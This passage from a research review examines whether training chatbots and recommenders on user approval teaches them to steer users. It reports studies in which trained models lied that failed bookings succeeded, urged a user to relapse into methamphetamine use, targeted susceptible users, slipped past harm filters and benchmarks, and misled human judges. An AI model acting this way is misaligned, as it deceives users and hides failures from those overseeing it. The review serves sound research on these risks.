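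Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has had the best click rate. It earned about as many clicks as Q-learning, partly because its random phase includes a few polarising articles by chance. Q-learning still learned to polarise users each time they retrained it, so a system can learn to steer users even when steering has no large advantage.

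This way of learning needs a great deal of feedback. The recommender keeps a table with a separate estimate for each combination of past recommendations and clicks, and there are about 278,000 combinations for the last article alone. Encountering each combination once would take at least 278,000 simulated users. Many combinations are too unlikely to matter, but the recommender can't generalise from one to another, as it could with a neural network instead of a table.

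### Penalising shifts in advance

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to predict, before a recommender goes live, how it would change users' preferences. A model is trained on records of what users saw and chose. It infers a user's preferences from her choices so far and predicts her next choice. A company can then feed each prediction back into the model as if she had made that choice, and so simulate how her preferences would develop under the new recommender.

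Their baseline is a set of "safe" preferences. These can be the user's initial preferences, or the preferences she would develop if recommendations were random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalty adds up the following difference over time:

appeal of the chosen item under her actual preferences − its appeal under the safe preferences

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, 32 recommendations of one item raised a user's affinity for it from 0.1 to 0.9. If the penalty is measured against her initial preferences, it grows by 0.8 each time she later consumes the item. For a user whose affinity was 0.9 from the start, the same recommendation adds almost nothing. The penalty therefore removes much of the reward for creating a taste but leaves the reward for satisfying an existing one.

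In the simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement moved nearly all users' preferences to one spot, and a short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one on a measure that accounts for these shifts, and the short-sighted one scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. The learned model predicted shifts almost as well as the true rules did.

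The predictions depend on records from many different recommenders, because a new one will show users combinations of items that no previous system did. The penalty also applies equally to good and bad changes. Coming to love jazz through recommendations adds to it just as much as getting hooked on outrage, unless the user would have changed in the same way with random recommendations.

### Training chatbots on simulated thumbs

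Williams and colleagues trained their models with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each reply labelled good or bad, it measures how much more likely the model has become to write it than a reference copy of the model:

r = log (probability under the model in training / probability under the reference copy)

It compares r with a reference point z, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models and so reflects how far the model has moved overall. The value of a reply is then

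thumbs up: σ(β(r − z))
thumbs down: σ(β(z − r))

where σ is the logistic function. Training raises the total value, so liked replies become more likely and disliked ones less likely. The name comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and respond less and less to each further gain. The logistic curve flattens in the same way. A smaller β lets the model move further before it does.

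Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1, which restrains the model only loosely. If each of the 200 tokens in a liked reply becomes 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times as likely. With z at zero, the reply's value rises only from 0.50 to 0.73, so making the reply even more likely can still raise its value considerably.

They repeated the following cycle until approval stopped rising:

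1. The latest version of the model holds a batch of conversations.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The rest are discarded.
4. One pass of KTO on the labelled conversations produces the next version.

Ranking the conversations was a workaround. Language models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally, as real users do.

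The experiment had four environments. In *therapy-talk*, users describe an urge to do something harmful, such as drink or steal, and approve of replies that encourage it. In *booking-assistance*, a tool that users can't see fails to book a flight or a table, and users tend to disapprove if the chatbot admits the failure. In *action-advice*, users are unsure whether to try something risky. Those who do it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In *political-questions*, users reveal their politics and approve of replies that agree with them.

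The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Its safety training kept it almost entirely harmless at the start, except for some replies in the action-advice environment. Within a few cycles it learned harmful behaviour in every environment. It claimed failed bookings had succeeded, or asked users whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. It agreed with extreme political views. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit said she was thinking of selling her pharmacy's medication, it called the plan clever and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

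The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that trained only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. The behaviour therefore isn't specific to KTO or to one model.

### How many ratings it took

Each cycle used 160 conversations per environment. That figure probably applies to each of the 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or hotel bookings. Williams and colleagues prepared 3,200 openings for each one, which is exactly enough for 20 cycles of 160 without a repeat. One sixteenth of 160 is 10, so each sub-environment supplied 10 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down per cycle.

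| Environment | Sub-environments | Conversations per cycle | Labelled conversations per cycle | Labelled conversations in five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking-assistance | 4 | 640 | 80 | 400 |
| Political-questions | 4 | 640 | 80 | 400 |
| Action-advice | 8 | 1,280 | 160 | 800 |
| Therapy-talk | 12 | 1,920 | 240 | 1,200 |

If "a few cycles" means about five, the models learned to steer from between 400 and 1,200 labelled conversations. If the 160 instead covered a whole environment, the total would be about 100. Either way, the optimizer used far fewer labels than the 6,000 ratings per style needed to establish a two-point approval gap.

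One reason is that the approval gaps were large, and the labels were far more informative than ordinary ratings. Suppose 2% of the model's replies steer, and the simulated user reliably scores those replies highest. About three of the 160 conversations then contain steering, and all three are among the ten that get a thumbs up. Steering therefore rises from 2% of the model's replies to about 30% of the replies it learns to repeat. If half that increase carries over into the next version, about 26 of the next 160 conversations contain steering, more than enough to receive all ten thumbs up.

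Real ratings would favor steering far less strongly than the simulated ones. If 90% of users approve of steering replies, 80% approve of the others, and everyone is equally likely to rate, steering replies get about 2.2% of the thumbs up and 1% of the thumbs down. An optimizer could still learn from that difference, but it would need many more ratings. If people rate mainly when they feel strongly, real ratings will be somewhat closer to the simulated ones.

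Sparse ratings also take longer to collect. The simulation labelled one conversation in eight, about 20 times the share of turns that Google's developers rated in Nam and colleagues' logs. At the developers' rate of 0.6%, collecting 400 ratings for a given situation takes about 67,000 replies in that situation. If one reply in a thousand concerns a failed booking, the service has to produce about 67 million replies to collect 400 ratings on failed bookings. A large chatbot service could do that in weeks or months, but a small one might never produce that many.

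### Finding the susceptible users

In another set of therapy-talk runs, most simulated users approved only of sound advice. The rest, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved of encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly. This result fits the earlier calculation for a recognisable group of that size.

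The model learned harmful behaviour even when the profiles didn't describe anyone as gullible. Williams and colleagues ran versions in which half the users were susceptible, and each version used a different clue to identify them. In one, the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullible profiles. The word "gullible" may have made the starting model more careful, and so slower to discover that such users approve of encouragement.

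In another version, susceptible and ordinary users opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation continued. It encouraged harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with ordinary ones. Indiscriminate harm may be less common when fewer users are susceptible, because when the model is unsure, encouraging a user increases its expected reward only if that user is likely enough to approve.

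Williams and colleagues also gave a trained model a private scratchpad and asked it to explain its goals before replying. One simulated user was three days off methamphetamine and afraid that he would lose his job because he was exhausted. His profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot. The model wrote that the drug was the only way for him to stay alert and keep his job, and advised him to take a small dose. When the profile instead described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model advised him not to relapse. Its reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded anything written in a scratchpad. Such reasoning is weak evidence of what produced the advice.

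### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety examples into every cycle. Even when these made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. This is probably because general examples of good conduct don't contradict the lesson that one recognisable kind of user likes encouragement, so the model can learn both.

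They also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried three ways of judging harm: a plain instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale. In a fourth version, they used the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, they removed most of the harmful examples, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

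In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often let this through, although the filtering model could see the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. A user who is told that a failed booking succeeded will find out on arriving at the hotel, but one who has been talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking failed.

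Public benchmarks mostly did not detect the change. Training on users' approval often did not change scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training. A benchmark question about general knowledge contains no sign that the person asking is susceptible, so it never triggers the behaviour. Adding safety data improved some of the scores without removing the harm, which could mislead a developer who relied on them.

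The harmful behaviour carried over to some new situations. When Williams and colleagues moved a model trained only on action-advice to booking-assistance, it consistently lied about bookings. The benchmarks therefore missed harmful behaviour that extended beyond the model's training environment.

Most of these conversations lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Williams and colleagues blame their training method, which wasn't good enough at optimising over many turns. These runs are therefore poor evidence that long conversations are safe.

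### Audiences that vote

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 items. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them in the role of 20 different people. The model then trained once on the messages that won the most votes, so each task used 20,480 individual choices to select 1,024 training messages.

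A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what each of the 20 people thought of the messages. This richer feedback helped surprisingly little. On social media, where it helped most compared with the original model, it raised the average share of contests won from 54.1% to 55.0%. The table shows how often the models, despite instructions to stay truthful, wrote problematic messages before and after this training.

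| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

El and Zou stress the relative increases, such as 189% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. That is the clearest change in the table, at about four standard errors if there was one message for each of 1,024 test items. Most of the other changes could each be due to chance, although nine of the ten rates rose. The tenth, Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, fell by about two standard errors.

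Most of the models' sales gains must have come from something other than deception, such as livelier writing. The trained Llama model's sales pitches won 55.9% of contests against the original model's, 5.9 points above an even split. But the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose by only about 0.3 percentage points, or three pitches in 1,024. Even if each of those three had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points.

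El and Zou showed participants pairs of Llama's sales texts, and the participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Its advantage with the simulated audience was almost exactly the same size. This is encouraging for using simulated users, at least for simple choices between advertisements.

### Thanks for failed work

Learning from users' reactions can also make a model worse at its job. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models work for simulated users by day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. In most of the 127 runs, which lasted up to a year, a model with 0.6 billion parameters bought products in a simulated online shop. When the judge knew which attempts had really succeeded, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

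A deployed system usually has only its users' reactions to learn from, so Kongsilp trained a separate model to score them. In one experiment, some of the simulated users gave up politely. One asked for a pair of loafers, got nothing, thanked the shopping model warmly and left. The scoring model gave this reaction its top score. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on between one and three such failures on the first night. The next day it had almost stopped buying anything and scored between 0 and 3, and its score never recovered.

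So few examples could do so much damage partly because each step of an attempt was a separate training example. An attempt without a purchase runs to the limit of 15 steps, while a successful one usually takes three or four, so one failed attempt that received thanks outweighed about four successes. Two of five runs still collapsed when each attempt counted equally. Once a model has stopped buying, it also has no successes left to learn from, so any thanks it gets reinforce the failure.

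A stricter version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints as successes, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored nearly as well as those trained on true outcomes. But clear approval was rare, leaving about two usable attempts a day, and by day 60 the four runs' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp did not establish why they fell.

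In a customer service test, customers couldn't see whether agents had done what they asked. One customer asked an agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent didn't do it, but the customer couldn't see the airline's database and thanked the agent. The reader correctly judged that the customer was satisfied, so the agents learned from the failed conversation. About 80% of the conversations they learned from were failures like this.

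After 30 days of learning from users' reactions, agents with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of their test tasks, down from 23%. Agents trained on true outcomes also got worse, falling to 13%, so nightly training itself caused some of the decline. With only three runs of each kind, the overall difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where agents trained on reactions completed 2% and agents trained on true outcomes completed 35%.

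Kongsilp measured how well the agents did their tasks but not whether they came to get more thanks, so these runs don't show that the agents learned to steer users. The customer service test still resembles booking-assistance in that the user can't see that the work failed. Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit this by claiming success, whereas Kongsilp's agents may only have copied failures that nobody had noticed.

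### What the experimenter writes in

The simulations differ in how much of the users' susceptibility comes from the experimenter's instructions. In therapy-talk, the prompts determine which users approve of harmful encouragement, so the experimenter assumes that encouragement wins approval. Kongsilp's customers were not told to be gullible and approved of failures because they lacked information. El and Zou's audience was also not told to prefer false claims.

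Simulated users can therefore show what an optimizer learns from a given pattern of approval, but not how common that pattern is among real people. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% in therapy-talk rather than estimating it. They argue that the result matters as long as some small fraction of real users would give such ratings. That is reasonable, though how quickly a company's model would find those users depends on how many there are and how strongly they approve.

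The speed of learning is a real measurement because the experiments trained a real language model that had safety training and whose starting habits weren't scripted. Random variation in Llama's nearly harmless replies was enough for KTO to train the model toward harmful ones within a few cycles. But the speed was measured with clear, consistent and plentiful ratings, which real users rarely give.

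In three of the four environments, the replies were rated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model that the training started from. An optimizer could raise its score by finding phrases that this model rates highly but people don't like. El and Zou's test with people reduces this concern for advertisements, but it doesn't show whether people would approve of being encouraged to steal.

Simulated users also leave before they experience the consequences of what the model tells them. In booking-assistance, no simulated user arrives at the airport without a ticket, returns to give a thumbs down, or cancels a subscription. Real users would come to disapprove of some lies over time, but they might not disapprove of subtler steering. Testing this with real people would mean repeatedly deploying versions of a model that might encourage them to drink or gamble. Williams and colleagues cite cost and ethics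 as reasons for using simulated users instead.

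## Whether people give higher ratings when they are steered

Researchers can measure approval gaps in real people by giving them either a flattering chatbot or a frank one and comparing the ratings. The measured gaps can replace the ones the simulations assumed. A gap is evidence of steering only if the flattering chatbot also changed what people believed or wanted.

### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both ratings and judgments in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The first two used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the person asking, while GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants imagined being that person and read either a reply that affirmed their behaviour or one that agreed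 with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 participants each described a real conflict from their past and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

The table shows how much the affirming replies raised or lowered participants' answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Live chat |
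|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the affirming adviser more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

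In the live chats, participants' belief that they were right moved more than twice as far as their rating of the reply. The approval gap and the change in belief appeared together, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. People may enjoy hearing that they were right, and might have given the same rating even if their beliefs hadn't changed. An optimizer is rewarded for the affirming reply in either case.

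Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by calling the model a second time to remove validating language from each draft. In one of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not for information.

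In another study, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a study with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with one chatbot over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated it more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and this difference persisted. Their helpfulness ratings didn't rise over time, whereas they would have in Dean and Morgenstern's model, in which liking something makes people like it more. Only the feeling of being understood grew, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

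Some preferences did shift outside the chats. The sycophantic group's preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot's advice was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70). These effects are small, but they were measured against a neutral chatbot, and a claim about preference shifts needs that kind of baseline.

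The effects did not come mainly from an identifiable vulnerable group in either set of experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high prior trust in AI. A system optimized for this approval wouldn't have to find a susceptible 2% of users first, because the average user already gives it.

### People who don't reward more flattery

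An optimizer rarely starts from a blunt model, so the comparison that matters for further training is between a current assistant and a more flattering version of it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made that comparison with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

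The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, and the version without instructions scored 4.41. Neither sycophantic version did better than the uninstructed one, and after adjustment both scored lower than it by less than 0.2 points. The uninstructed model already agreed with users' stated views between 72% and 80% of the time on standard tests, so further agreement may do little to raise satisfaction.

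This is the best evidence against a runaway process in which each update cycle adds more flattery. But judging by the published confidence intervals, the experiment was too small to reliably detect differences of less than about 0.4 points, which is a large gap for a company with millions of ratings.

Participants changed their stated opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. The accuracy-first version left people less confident more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the uninstructed model. So most of the extra satisfaction seems to have come from matching the views people already held rather than from steering people toward new ones.

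Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment helps a little, because it varied tone separately from agreement. A warm, human-like style had no clear effect on ratings of the reply's quality, while agreement did. It is still unclear whether people would rate more tactful disagreement as highly as agreement.

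People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large difference. But Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the affirming model as "objective" or "fair". People probably find flattery harder to notice when it concerns a quarrel in which they already feel wronged.

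Some users object when they notice a chatbot flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found complaints about lost trust in about 1.29% of the online discussions of ChatGPT it analyzed. One user wrote, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." Others, including a mental health professional, defended the affirming style. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 45% of participants preferred one of the two chatbots that didn't flatter, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

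These users lower the average reward for flattery, but an optimizer that could identify them would learn to be frank with them and keep flattering everyone else.

### Wrong answers that look right

Flattery is only one way to win approval without being useful. For a time, the standard evidence for another was an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct. Thirty-five people judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten student programmers judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, so they had a reason to look for mistakes.

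Wen and colleagues ran the training with two different reward models for the stories and a pair of simple tests for the programs. Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, while the answers became barely more accurate. The judges' approval of wrong answers rose much further:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
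| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model that answered questions about stories invented quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The model that wrote programs produced tangled code that passed the few tests the judges thought to run.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The model being trained was given such short extracts that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model and gave the full stories to both that model and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training,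 and the sign of cheating, a rising reward with falling accuracy, disappeared.

They repaired only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they reject the claim that the experiment showed models learning to mislead from ordinary RLHF.

The faults affect what the model learned, but they don't undermine the evidence of how the judges reacted. When a model had no way to be right and training rewarded it for sounding right, people paid to catch errors approved its wrong answers more often, by 18 to 24 percentage points. When the model could find the right answer, it mostly learned to give it. Training on approval is therefore more dangerous when a model can't find the right answer, as in predicting whether a particular restaurant will survive, than when it can get a thumbs-up by being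 correct.

### Training on changed minds

Persuasion experiments measure changes in belief directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training models to persuade raised their effect on opinions by up to 51%, and a better prompt raised it by up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than making the model larger or tailoring its message to the individual. The gains came from putting more information into the conversations, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

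Models have kept improving at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 successor to these experiments, compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

But a company that collects thumbs doesn't see whose mind has changed. Its optimizer can learn to persuade only if persuaded users approve more often than the others, and the resulting approval gap is a product:

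approval gap = extra share of users persuaded × (approval among persuaded users − approval among the rest)

Suppose a new style persuades an extra 10% of users, and being persuaded makes a user five percentage points more likely to press thumbs up. The new style would then raise approval by half a point. If approval starts at 80%, an experimenter would need about 99,000 ratings of each style to detect that difference, whereas a survey of users' beliefs would need only a few hundred people per style to detect the persuasion. If persuasion doesn't affect approval at all, it can't be detected from ratings, however many are collected.

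A reply can certainly get higher ratings without being more persuasive. Cheng and colleagues showed participants the same reply but told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Participants rated its quality and their trust in it higher when they thought a person had written it, but it changed their judgments just as much when they thought an AI had. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, satisfaction differed between versions, but the frequency of opinion change did not. Results on persuasive power therefore show what a model could do to its users, but give little evidence about whether training on ratings would lead it to do so.

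### Thumbs on real conversations

The closest evidence on that link comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The researchers used a language model to classify conversations by their potential to disempower the user, which meant giving the user false beliefs, replacing their own value judgments, or leading them to actions that don't fit their values. For example, a reply of "CONFIRMED" to someone who suspects a conspiracy against them could give them a false belief. Severe cases involving false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer.

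Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it isn't explained only by people rating personal advice more generously than coding help.

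Users who apparently adopted a false belief during a conversation with Claude still gave more thumbs up than average, and most showed no regret. But ratings were well below average where there were signs that Claude had distorted users' actions or value judgments. Many people who had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted regretted it at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

The first group is the closest thing to direct evidence that people rate a conversation higher when it has misled them. It isn't proof, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them, and people looking for confirmation may give more thumbs-up in general. Anthropic also warns that users who leave feedback may not be typical and tend to rate conversations that stand out.

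The second group shows that people can change their ratings once they see the consequences, which is why some proposals call for training on ratings given in hindsight. It also shows that ordinary ratings seldom reflect regret, since Sharma and colleagues could detect it only when a user came back to the same conversation to complain. The woman whose restaurant closes after two years is unlikely to find the old chat and change her thumbs up.

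A tendency in users' ratings doesn't necessarily carry over to a model trained on them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They selected among these using one of Anthropic's preference models, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model's other training aims may have offset users' liking for such replies, but they didn't train it to penalise them.

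### From measured gaps to numbers of ratings

Wen and colleagues' judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, so their figures can be used directly in the sample-size formula. Cheng and colleagues used seven-point ratings, which first have to be converted to a thumbs-up rate. The confidence interval for the live chats implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the gap of 0.46 points is about a third of a standard deviation. Suppose users press thumbs up when their private rating passes a threshold, and 80% of ratings for the disapproving chatbot pass it. Adding a third of a standard deviation to every rating raises that share to about 88%.

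| Measured gap | Ratings per style | Responses per style at a 0.6% rating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong story answers, 41.0% to 65.1% (Wen and colleagues) | 63 | 11,000 |
| Wrong programs, 29.6% to 47.9% (Wen and colleagues) | 110 | 18,000 |
| Affirming chatbot, 80% to 88% (Cheng and colleagues) | 340 | 56,000 |
| All story answers, up 6.0 points (Wen and colleagues) | At most 1,100 | At most 180,000 |

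A system could learn even faster from direct choices. People chose the sycophantic chatbot 273 times, and the test statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report implies that they chose the other two about 125 and 102 times. If people chose between pairs in the same proportions, they would pick the sycophantic chatbot over the more popular of the other two about 69% of the time, and about 50 comparisons would be enough to establish that preference. But in Naveed and Fain's experiment, the measured gain from making a current model more sycophantic was zero or slightly negative, so an optimizer would have had no gain to learn from.

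All of these gaps are well above the two points used in earlier examples, but they compare styles that differ in every reply. In a deployed model, the steering style may be rare. Moderate or severe potential for false beliefs appeared in roughly one Claude conversation in 200. If such replies have the eight-point advantage from the live chats and users rate 0.6% of replies, a reward model that could recognise them would need about 135 ratings of them, given plenty of ratings for ordinary replies. Collecting those 135 ratings would take about 4.5 million replies. These figures come from three different groups of users, so the result is only a rough estimate.

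If retraining doubled the frequency of such replies to one in 100, the model's overall approval would rise by only 0.04 points. A company that compared the two versions by their share of thumbs up would need about 16 million ratings of each to detect the change, and it would take about 2.7 billion replies per version to collect them.

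## Field evidence that recommenders change preferences

Recommenders were learning from clicks and ratings long before chatbots were, so social media and video sites are good places to look for evidence of whether optimizers change what people want. But the claim that an algorithm changed its users can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

Suppose a video site starts recommending boxing to a man who has never cared about it. His exposure changes as soon as boxing appears on his screen. His behaviour changes if he clicks on it, which he might do only because the site is offering him less of everything else. His preferences have changed if he would now pick boxing more often from the same menu he had before, or if he looks for it elsewhere. To detect a change in beliefs, researchers have to survey people outside the feed and compare their answers with those of people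 shown a different feed.

Platforms automatically log what they show users and what users do, but they have to infer what users prefer. Ratings are behaviour too, although companies usually treat them as reports of what people like.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many recommenders show a predicted rating next to an item, such as four stars out of five. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to re-rate films. Without a prediction, people mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When they saw a prediction one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to move towards it, whether or not it was accurate. They could still detect that a system was manipulating its predictions.

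Those participants were remembering films, so the predictions might only have filled gaps in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore tested people who had just watched or read something for the first time, in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). The figures below come from their 2011 workshop paper on the experiments, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*. Each row compares ratings given after a high prediction with ratings given after a prediction three stars lower.

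| What people rated | People in the comparison | Difference in their ratings | Pull per star of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sitcom episode, with an invented prediction | 60 | 0.70 stars | 0.23 stars |
| Various television shows, with a real prediction moved up or down | 98 | 0.52 stars | 0.17 stars |
| Jokes, with a real prediction moved up or down | 61 | 1.06 stars | 0.35 stars |

In the sitcom experiment, some participants saw the prediction only after the episode ended. Their ratings still differed by 0.55 stars, which is not significantly less than 0.70. A prediction shown after the episode can't have made it more enjoyable to watch, so the prediction probably influenced people as they decided what rating to give. However, with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on how much people enjoyed the episode.

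The predictions' effect also seemed to depend on trust in the recommender. When the researchers described it as an early test version, the difference in ratings between high and low predictions shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people were not just copying a number. But the drop is only about 1.3 standard errors, so this experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion.

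An optimizer that controlled the displayed prediction could raise its approval ratings without recommending anything better. The difference of 0.52 stars for television shows is about half a standard deviation. A difference that size would mean that if 70% of viewers pressed thumbs up after seeing the lowered prediction, about 85% would after seeing the raised one. By the usual sample-size formula, about 110 ratings of each version are enough to detect that difference.

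The pull also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. If the recommender predicts one star too many for a joke, the user rates the joke about 0.35 stars too high, and the system records an error of 0.65 stars instead of one. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that these distorted ratings then contaminate the data used for later recommendations. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that graphical displays bias ratings less than numbers do, but no display they tested removed the bias.

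Predictions can also affect spending. In an experiment described by the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, each extra star in a song's recommendation raised the price participants were willing to pay by 10–15%. They may have come to like the song more or taken the stars as information about its quality.

### Fifty comics in half an hour

The basic bandit problem assumes that users' tastes stay fixed while the algorithm learns them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, using workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read 50 comics from five series and rated each comic from 1 to 9. The series were a family comic, an office comic, a gag comic, a conservative political cartoon and a liberal one. The researchers chose comics because they are quick to read and few people have strong feelings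 about them. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks.

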